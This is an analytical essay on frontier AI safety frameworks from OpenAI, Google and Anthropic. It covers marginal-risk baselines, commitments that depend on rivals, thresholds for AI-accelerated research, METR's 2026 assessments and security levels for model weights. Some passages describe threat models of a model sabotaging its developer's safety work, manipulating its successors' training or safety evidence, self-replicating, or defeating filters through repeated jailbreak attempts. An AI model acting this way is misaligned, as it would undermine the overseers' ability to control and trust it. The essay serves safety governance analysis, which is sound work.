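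OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, mixes a moving baseline with a fixed one. A model can qualify for the lowest biological tier by offering minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". It belongs in the next tier if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. What is publicly available improves every year, so a model can come to fit both descriptions. The imaginary model above adds little to what people can download today but a great deal to what they had in 2021. OpenAI would presumably place it in the higher tier, but the wording leaves this unclear.

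Read literally, Meta's "uniquely enable" test has the most lenient baseline, because if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither would be unique. The Frontier Model Forum notes, however, that testers also measure how much risk a model poses.

A fixed year avoids this problem but makes testing harder. Researchers who run a trial in 2026 cannot give their comparison group the internet of 2021, because search engines now answer questions with AI and many participants have already learned from chatbots. A fixed year can also make the effects of other changes look like effects of AI. If laboratory services have become cheaper since 2021, novices will do better than they did then even if the model doesn't help them.

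### How risk climbs when the baseline moves

Suppose a company approves any model that raises risk by less than 25% over the best model already released, and each new release raises it by 10%. Every release passes, but the increases multiply, so after *n* releases the risk is 1.1^*n* times its starting level.

| Releases | Increase over the previous model | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
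| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 10% | 1.3 times |
| 8 | 10% | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6 times |
| 25 | 10% | 10.8 times |

If the yearly risk of a catastrophe began at 1 in 2,000 and the public would tolerate 1 in 1,000, the eighth release would exceed that limit even though no one had failed a test.

The rule also rewards small steps. A company that went straight from the starting point to the tenth model would raise the risk by 159% and fail, while a company that got there in ten releases would pass every time. Small steps are becoming more common. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve and release models more often than before, with less new training.

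Defenders of marginal tests can rightly reply that each approval was correct when considered separately. Withholding the fifth model would have prevented only a 10% increase, and a rival might have released something similar a month later. But this also means that no single company's decision controls the total.

Google's procedure for new versions of a model limits this kind of drift. Google compares a new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, which may be several releases back. If it regarded a 30% increase as material, the third 10% step would count as material, but it would not if Google compared each version only with the previous release. However, Google requires another full assessment only if the increase could also undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. One of those reasons may be that other companies' models are just as capable, so if rivals have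 improved in the meantime, Google's reasons could still hold.

### Dated baselines, budgets and collective limits

The simplest remedy is to compare every model with the same year. If the limit were twice the 2021 risk, the eighth release in the table would fail. But this works only once for each threshold, because after one model crosses it, all its more capable successors will too, and the comparison with 2021 no longer shows which of them need more protection. The company then needs a higher threshold, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic have for novel weapons.

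Under a cumulative budget, regulators or companies would decide how much AI may add to the yearly risk in total, and each release would use up part of that amount. Unlike a comparison with 2021, a budget can count changes that leave a model's abilities the same, such as giving it to ten times as many people. It also treats open and closed models differently, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers and recover that part of the budget, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

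The budget would be hard to divide. If twelve developers had to keep their combined added risk to 1 in 1,000 per year, an equal share would be about 1 in 12,000 each. A company that arrived after the others had used up the budget would have to stay out or buy a share from them. Someone would also have to estimate each model's risk well enough to charge for it, and the estimates for cyberattacks and biological weapons are far too rough for that.

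A collective limit applies the same capability threshold and safeguards to every developer, so that no company can excuse itself by pointing to another. Anthropic thinks this is probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into effect. It wants outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough, and countries to harmonize their rules so that developers don't gravitate to the weakest. A collective limit avoids the need to divide up a budget, but it has to cover every developer that could build a dangerous model, including those abroad that publish their weights.

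California's law already does a little of this. OpenAI says the risks it must manage under the law include a model "materially" contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. That wording seems to concern whether the model helped, and it has no exception for attackers who could have used a rival's model instead.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reserve some freedom to take their rivals' conduct into account.

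OpenAI's clause applies if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, which in context means relaxing them. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may make the change only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
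- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the clause, mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it, though outsiders could seldom confirm this rigorously.

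Of the three conditions, public acknowledgment is the one outsiders can best check. But OpenAI's framework also lets its Safety Advisory Group consider rivals without meeting those conditions. When the group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rival models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on them. The group could conclude that weaker safeguards suffice because a rival's are weak, and OpenAI could treat this as an ordinary judgment that needs no announcement.

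Google routinely makes this comparison in its decisions. For misuse, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and poorly protected, because its own release would then probably add little risk. It may also accept security for its model weights that matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. The passages that allow this do not require Google to announce that it has relied on a rival, and "match" is a lower standard than OpenAI's "more protective".

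Google says its protections would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A thief who wants a dangerous model will steal the least protected one that is good enough. For models that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, Google recommends very strong security but emphasizes that the whole field must adopt it.

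### Anthropic's collective-action argument

Anthropic used a broader argument to justify dropping its pledge to pause unilaterally. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do together. If one company stopped to build protections while others kept training and releasing weakly protected models, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This could leave the world less safe than if the company had carried on. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

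Safeguards cost money that a careless rival can save. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival with the same hardware and no monitoring could use that computation for training or serving customers.

The argument depends on what rivals would do if a leading company paused. They might speed up, because they would gain its customers and some of its staff, or slow down, if they had been hurrying mainly to keep up with it. The argument also depends on whether a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding to the competition.

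In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks that how companies build AI matters enormously when many of them can build it. His strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices.

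In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks getting others to adopt them does not justify a faster race. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

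Events in late 2026 offer some evidence about whether companies can hold back. On November 18, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

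So leading companies can hold back without a law that binds their competitors. But each announced its restraint when its main rival was also holding something back, and Anthropic's pause applied to general release. A company that stops releasing models loses revenue but can keep using them for research, so it need not fall behind technically. Anthropic's argument is mainly about companies that stop development, and its own pause provides little evidence about what happens to them.

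#### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise with commitments that depend on its position. The two that could require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
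| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

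The first two commitments cover a race in which Anthropic is clearly ahead and a race in which everyone is careful. Suppose instead that three competitors are close behind, two with strong protections and one with weak ones. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither commitment requires a delay. This is also the most dangerous situation, according to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover, but that leaves the decision open.

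Anthropic said in its amended prospectus of November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, so these gaps now matter in practice. If its models now count as highly capable, Anthropic has to judge whether it has a clear lead and how careful its competitors are. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

Anthropic also set rules for relying on marginal risk. These apply if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small. It must then publish:

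- what it knows about competitors' abilities and protections, and how that affected its assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models available or making more capable ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to what others have already done. This is more disclosure than Google requires of itself. It prevents a company from reporting only "low marginal risk" when the total is alarming, but it doesn't limit the total.

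OpenAI's clause takes effect after a rival has acted, while Anthropic loosened its promise before any rival had created the situation it feared. Anthropic could answer that a company should not leave a promise in place if it expects to break it. But Anthropic could have added an explicit exception for a rival's recklessness, which would have kept the original commitment in force until that happened.

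### Problems with citing rivals

Anthropic defines marginal analysis as arguing that its own risks are relatively low given those "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. Other companies' risks are unavoidable only from Anthropic's point of view, and each competitor could likewise call Anthropic's risks unavoidable. Three companies could each truthfully say that holding back alone would change little, even though all three could have held back together.

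Requiring each company to do better than a careless rival may not stop protections from weakening. If three companies' safeguards block 90%, 80% and 50% of attempted misuse, the two stronger companies could drop to 51% and still do better than the third. The company with the weakest safeguards would then set the standard, which is what Anthropic warned would happen if one company paused.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent much of this if the company applies it honestly, because attackers don't all switch to the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose 100 people want to misuse one company's model, and a rival's equally capable model has no safeguards. Anyone the company blocks either gives up or switches to the rival.

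| Blocked people who switch | People who get help if the company blocks 90% | People who get help if it blocks 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| Half | 55 | 75 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

Strong safeguards still help when a rival's model lacks them, because many of the people they block would not switch. These people may not know that another model would help, or may lack the hardware or skill to run one that they have to download. Some have no firm plan and would lose interest. A company that cites a rival's model to justify weaker safeguards should therefore estimate how many would-be attackers use that model, but no company has published a good way to do this.

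The rival model may also be weaker at a step the attack requires. Two models can have similar scores on general tests while only one can diagnose a failed laboratory procedure, and a biological attack succeeds only if every step works. In the same example, suppose the company's model gives an attacker a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the rival's gives 1 in 10,000. Even if everyone who is blocked switches to the rival, weakening the filter so that it blocks 50% of attackers instead of 90% would nearly triple the expected number of successful attacks, from 0.019 to 0.055. A rival's overall rating is therefore poor evidence that its model makes another company's safeguards redundant.

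Companies will also find it hard to check what their rivals have done. Anyone can download an open model and test it, but customers can use a closed model only with its filters on. They can't easily tell what it could do without the filters, or how closely the rival monitors its accounts. A company that wants to relax its own rules would be judging a competitor on incomplete evidence, and would have a financial interest in finding that competitor careless.

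Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for some dangers but not others. If a bioterrorist can choose between two equally helpful models, the second adds little to the risk. But if two companies each run a model that might sabotage its own developer's safety work, the second model's risk adds to the first's. Google seems to recognize this. It lists the abilities and protections of other public models among the factors for accepting misuse risk from a release, but leaves them out of the corresponding factors for automated AI research and misalignment. It still compares its security with that of others in both cases.

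### How much time a unilateral threshold buys

If only one company restricts its model, it delays the danger only until someone releases a comparable model without safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both first completed the full simulated network attack in April 2026, so neither company had a meaningful lead in being able to do it at all. Their restrictions still served a purpose because both companies restricted access. The delay is more likely to end with the release of an open model, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

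The expected-harm model for cyberattacks gives a rough value for the delay. Anterola and colleagues estimate that, for Mythos Preview, adding filters to public access would prevent $28.6 billion of harm a year and vetting customers would prevent about $67.6 billion, for as long as attackers had no equivalent. The lag behind the best closed models varies by ability and changes with each release, so the table uses three assumed values.

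| Time until a comparable unguarded model appears | Harm prevented by filters | Harm prevented by vetting customers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| 6 months | $14 billion | $34 billion |
| 12 months | $29 billion | $68 billion |

The dollar figures are illustrative and assume that the benefit disappears as soon as the unguarded model arrives. Even so, with a three-month lag, the safeguard would prevent several times the $1 billion in harm that California counts as a catastrophe, although California's figure is for a single incident and these totals cover many. The expectation that someone else will soon release an unguarded model is therefore a weak reason to skip a safeguard, unless that release is only weeks away.

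The benefit also recurs with each new model the leading company protects. If open models stay six months behind, each new dangerous ability will become available without safeguards six months later than it otherwise would. Safeguards at a company that trails the open models don't create this delay, because attackers already have better models.

General benchmarks can give the wrong lag between open models and the leading model. A threshold for cyberattacks needs the lag measured on cyberattacks, and it should allow for what a determined user could spend. Models get further in the simulated attack with a larger computing budget, so a well-funded criminal group using an older open model could catch up sooner than equal-budget tests suggest.

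The leading company can also shorten its own lead by releasing a model, because rivals can use its answers to train their own, a technique known as distillation. In 2024, Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its basic security standard because models at that level did not yet have dangerous abilities, but said distillation remained a concern for more capable models. A company that offers a powerful model to the public, even with good filters, may therefore lose its lead sooner than one that offers it only to vetted customers.

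Defenders have to be able to use the time. Six months is long enough for software makers to fix many of the flaws a new model can find, especially if the developer gives them access first. That would help much less against an engineered pandemic, because governments can take years to approve vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation in public buildings.

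## Thresholds for autonomy and AI research acceleration

If AI systems sped up AI research, defenders would have less time to prepare for every threat. Suppose a developer sets a warning to trigger a year before a model becomes dangerous, and needs nine months to build the safeguards. If progress doubles in speed, the warning comes only six months ahead and the safeguards are finished three months late. Anthropic gives this acceleration its own threshold partly because it could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

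Working back from an acceptable level of harm doesn't suit the danger of faster AI research. For a cyberattack, an analyst can name the attacker, list the steps and estimate the damage, but faster AI research has no attacker or particular victims, and the people using the model may be the company's own staff doing their ordinary jobs. Anterola and colleagues therefore drop their expected-harm formula here and point instead to the risks that automated research could worsen, such as concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems.

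Companies set thresholds for autonomy and AI research acceleration by how much research AI can do or by how fast AI is improving. Neither measures harm, so a threshold such as "twice the usual speed" reflects a judgment about when developments might move too fast for people to manage.

### From self-replication to research automation

The earliest thresholds were about models escaping. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated early signs that a model could replicate itself as a reason for stricter protections. Google's first framework, in May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. Testers can check some steps of this threat in isolation, such as renting a server.

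Developers later shifted their attention to models' ability to speed up AI research. Google dropped its self-replication level, and in April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication to its Research Categories, for which it sets no High or Critical thresholds. There is a good case for the change, because a model that copies itself to a rented server matters only if it can do something dangerous there, while a model that does excellent AI research can speed up the whole field without leaving its developer's computers.

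Anthropic's thresholds changed in the same direction. In 2024, Anthropic tested autonomy with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, it split its research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. It would reach the higher level if it dramatically accelerated "effective scaling", the growth in computing power after allowing for better algorithms.

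Anthropic's current policy still has a separate threshold for autonomy, but it now focuses on sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. The threshold applies if such a system could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first within AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. A self-replication test would miss this risk because the model would not need to copy itself to do either.

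### Anthropic's test for automated research

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company tests its models only on AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits their strengths.

One criterion is substitution, which requires that the models be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $2 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do all their work for $10 billion would qualify. The allowance makes sense because a company might pay extra for research that takes a week instead of a month. But requiring the models to replace all of the staff is demanding. A model that could replace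 95% of them would not qualify, even if the remaining 5% could then direct more research than the whole staff does today.

The other situation, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", could catch that case. It has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The new rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such contributions.
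- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The condition about the fastest earlier rate prevents a slow period from making ordinary progress look dramatic. If the fastest period before automation had a rate of 1.3 times the average, progress would have to reach 2.6 times the average to qualify.

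#### Why 9 becomes 81

Anthropic explains "double the rate" in a footnote. If developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the combined effect is a 9-fold increase in computing power. Because these gains multiply, two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year. An 18-fold increase would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

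Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because researchers improve the algorithms but the supply of chips still limits computing power. With the same numbers, if twice the productivity produced two years of algorithmic progress in one, algorithms would improve 9-fold and computing power would still grow 3-fold. The total would be 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate. To reach 81-fold with the same chips, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

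Even the 1.5 is optimistic, since it holds only if every extra hour of work turns into progress. In an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that work other than coding limits the gain from faster coding. If researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing ideas and interpreting results, instant coding would let them do at most twice as much, because that other work would take as long as before.

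Readers misunderstood an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. This could be read as doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 to make clear that the threshold refers to the abilities of AI.

### How OpenAI and Google draw the line

OpenAI's thresholds come from its 2025 Preparedness Framework. Google's come from the September 2025 version of its framework.

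| Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google, acceleration level | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past |
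| Google, automation level | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |

OpenAI's High threshold is about productivity, so a company could cross it while the overall pace of progress barely changed. It should therefore give the earliest warning of the four. OpenAI's Critical threshold is much further away, with the example of a generation of progress taking four weeks instead of about five months, roughly a fivefold speedup. Progress at twice the normal rate would meet Anthropic's test but fall well short of OpenAI's example.

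Google's automation level resembles Anthropic's substitution test but treats cost differently. A model that did the work for three times what the researchers cost could meet Anthropic's test but probably not Google's. Google's acceleration level sets no numerical threshold, so someone has to decide what "substantially" means.

### Testing for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on the rate of progress, which they say covers the wording of all three companies. Their procedure has three steps:

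1. Measure AI progress on some scale.
2. Establish a baseline trend in the rate of progress.
3. Determine whether a new model breaks the trend.

This test requires no judgment about what research consists of, unlike a test of whether a model could replace a research team. Outsiders can run it with published scores. It fits Google's acceleration level well but OpenAI's High level poorly, because High depends on how much a model helps individual researchers.

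The main drawback is the delay in detecting a faster pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models gain 15 points a year on some index and that a typical model scores up to 4 points above or below the trend. The pace then doubles to 30 points a year. After three months, the newest model is only about 4 points above the old trend, which could be chance. After six months it is 7.5 points above and the break is fairly clear, but the company has already made a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

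The true delay is longer, because a model's scores reflect research that preceded its training. Anthropic calls much of its evidence on acceleration "lagging indicators", and Zinner notes that a safety decision that waits for them can lag behind the work it is supposed to govern. Outsiders also have to wait for a model's release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

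METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress in the abilities that matter most for AI research is also getting harder to measure. And a company that deliberately slowed down would score lower on this test even if its models could have automated all its research, because a trend records only what the company did.

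### What the tests found in 2026

Anthropic first had trouble ruling out the lower of its two earlier levels, AI R&D-4, which covered automating entry-level research. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 instead of relying on the determination alone.

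That was a sensible way to handle an uncertain threshold, because the safety work went ahead whether or not the model had crossed it. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect without a threshold for entry-level work.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report, the first under the new policy, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report drew on a staff survey about using the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the wording and people's poor record of answering such questions accurately. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it.

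In August, Anthropic reported that early indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold, but no index of AI ability is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

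#### A quarter of the work, but no doubling

In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude carried out the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Despite this increase, it found no sustained doubling in the rate of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps people with the remaining work, so the real speedup could be higher. thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month.

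That month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct its work and set the research priorities. The announcement is poor evidence about whether OpenAI has reached its High threshold, which refers to a mid-career engineer. An intern sounds more junior, but several copies running continuously might help a researcher as much as one good engineer.

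#### METR's assessment in the autumn

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and so followed much the same steps as the trend-break procedure.

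They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the acceleration easily meets the attribution condition in Anthropic's test, and the dispute is about the size of the speedup.

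The size depends heavily on the baseline, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports:

| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Range across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier stretch had run 20% faster, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 under Anthropic's rule, which uses the fastest earlier rate. The index also covers tasks that are easy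 to check, so it may overstate AI's progress on other tasks.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even half that figure would show how far individual productivity gains can exceed the speedup in a company's progress.

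People who read the same evidence disagreed about the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had apparently crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. Thezvi went further and wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes no obstacles. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion.

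Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. Any threshold on research speed faces this conflict, because the best evidence that a company has crossed it also describes how the company did so.

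#### Crossing the threshold by forecast

In an October 26 filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On November 10, it declared the threshold met because of expected future models.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, gave Anthropic's uncertain assessment that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because a rate of progress is a property of a company and its whole series of models. This makes the threshold awkward to use for release decisions, which concern one model at a time.

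Counting expected progress deals well with the problem of delay, but it makes the argument depend on forecasts that nobody outside the company can check. Zinner found that Anthropic had not said which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

### The delay and the 14-day wait

Before announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering policy changes to keep people in control of that work.

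On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Business Standard reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it.

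Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei's five proposed principles for frontier AI legislation also include "speed limits" on self-improvement.

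Unlike a capability threshold, the waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to decide whether progress has doubled. But the wait may slow research very little, since staff can go on using the previous model. If a new model made research 10% faster than its predecessor did, losing it for 14 days would set the company back by 1.4 days of progress at the old pace. If it doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set the company back by 14 days. The wait therefore slows research most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when a delay is most useful.

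The wait may be more useful as time for testing. A deceptive model could not influence its successor until researchers started using it to build one, so two weeks of tests beforehand might catch the problem before it spreads to another model. This works only if Anthropic keeps the new model out of all work that makes future models more capable, which is difficult when staff use Claude to write most of their code.

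On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems pass each successive level. Some researchers would instead forbid fully autonomous self-improvement. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure of how far a system exceeds human ability, or common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. Until a common method exists, Anthropic has to judge for itself which test results should keep a model out of research after the 14 days end.

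## Matching safeguards to each threshold

How much protection a model needs once it reaches a threshold depends on the attacker in the threat model. If the danger is that thousands of novices will ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen, most of the protection has to come from usage controls, because almost none of them could break into a data center. These controls are training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers, and checking who holds an account. If the danger is a state laboratory, the developer needs strong security as well as good filters, because the laboratory's government could steal the model's weights and remove the refusals from its copy.

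### The risk that remains

Google first estimates a model's inherent risk, which is how dangerous it would be without safeguards, and then its residual risk, which is the danger that remains with them. A very capable model with excellent safeguards can pose less residual risk than a weaker model with poor ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unguarded model open to everyone would add a 1 in 200 chance per year of a catastrophic attack. Filters that stop 95% of would-be attackers would cut this to 1 in 4,000. But there is also a 2% chance each year that someone steals the weights and posts them online, where no filter applies. If *f* is the share of attackers the filters stop and *s* is the yearly chance of theft, then

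*residual risk = inherent risk × [(1 − s) × (1 − f) + s]*

This comes to about 1 in 2,900 per year, treating any theft as if it happened on January 1. Better filters and better security change the result by different amounts:

| Attackers the filters stop | Yearly chance of theft | Residual risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 99% | 2% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 1 in 9,500 |
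| 99% | 0.2% | 1 in 16,700 |

If the chance of theft is 2%, even perfect filters would leave a risk of 1 in 10,000. A developer whose filters already stop 99% of attackers should therefore spend its next dollar on security.

A realistic value for *f* is hard to find. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for abuse across conversations, which should catch some of the people who keep trying. The refusal rate is therefore not an estimate of how many attackers OpenAI would stop.

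OpenAI used to check its safeguards by repeating its tests of dangerous abilities on the protected model. It dropped this method as flawed in 2025, because a model that declines the test questions will score low even if a simple jailbreak would restore its full abilities. OpenAI now chooses how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be, but its framework doesn't state the required levels. AI Lab Watch objected that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

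### Security levels for model weights

Companies have a common scale for security. RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels based on the kind of attacker that a developer's defenses should usually stop. Google uses the scale to recommend a minimum level for each of its capability thresholds.

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
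| 1 | Amateurs | nowhere |
| 2 | Professionals making a limited effort | Biological, cyber and manipulation thresholds, with extra measures ("2+") |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and company insiders | Models that have substantially accelerated AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Models that can fully automate an AI research team |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | nowhere |

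At level 2+, Google might add background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and simulated attacks by well-resourced groups. Level 3 could include measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights on their own. Level 4 could isolate the weights, strengthen the data center and leave attackers fewer ways in. These are only examples, since Google commits to the goals of RAND's levels but not to the specific measures RAND lists. Two companies could therefore both claim level 3 and have quite different defenses.

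Google sometimes sets security below the level needed to stop the strongest attackers. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but sets security for such a model at level 2+ because automated defenses could limit the damage from a theft and stronger security would slow innovation. This reasoning depends on defenders learning of the theft and acting quickly. A state that stole a model would have good reason to hide the theft, and hospitals or water companies with old software may take years to fix known flaws.

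Developers also disagree about insiders. Google's 2+ adds protection against them, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and employees working for a state, from its security standard for biological risk. Anthropic thought that jailbreaks were a likelier route to an unguarded model and that few employees could steal one. It may be right about the likelihood, but a developer can usually fix a jailbreak, whereas a single insider who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model permanently.

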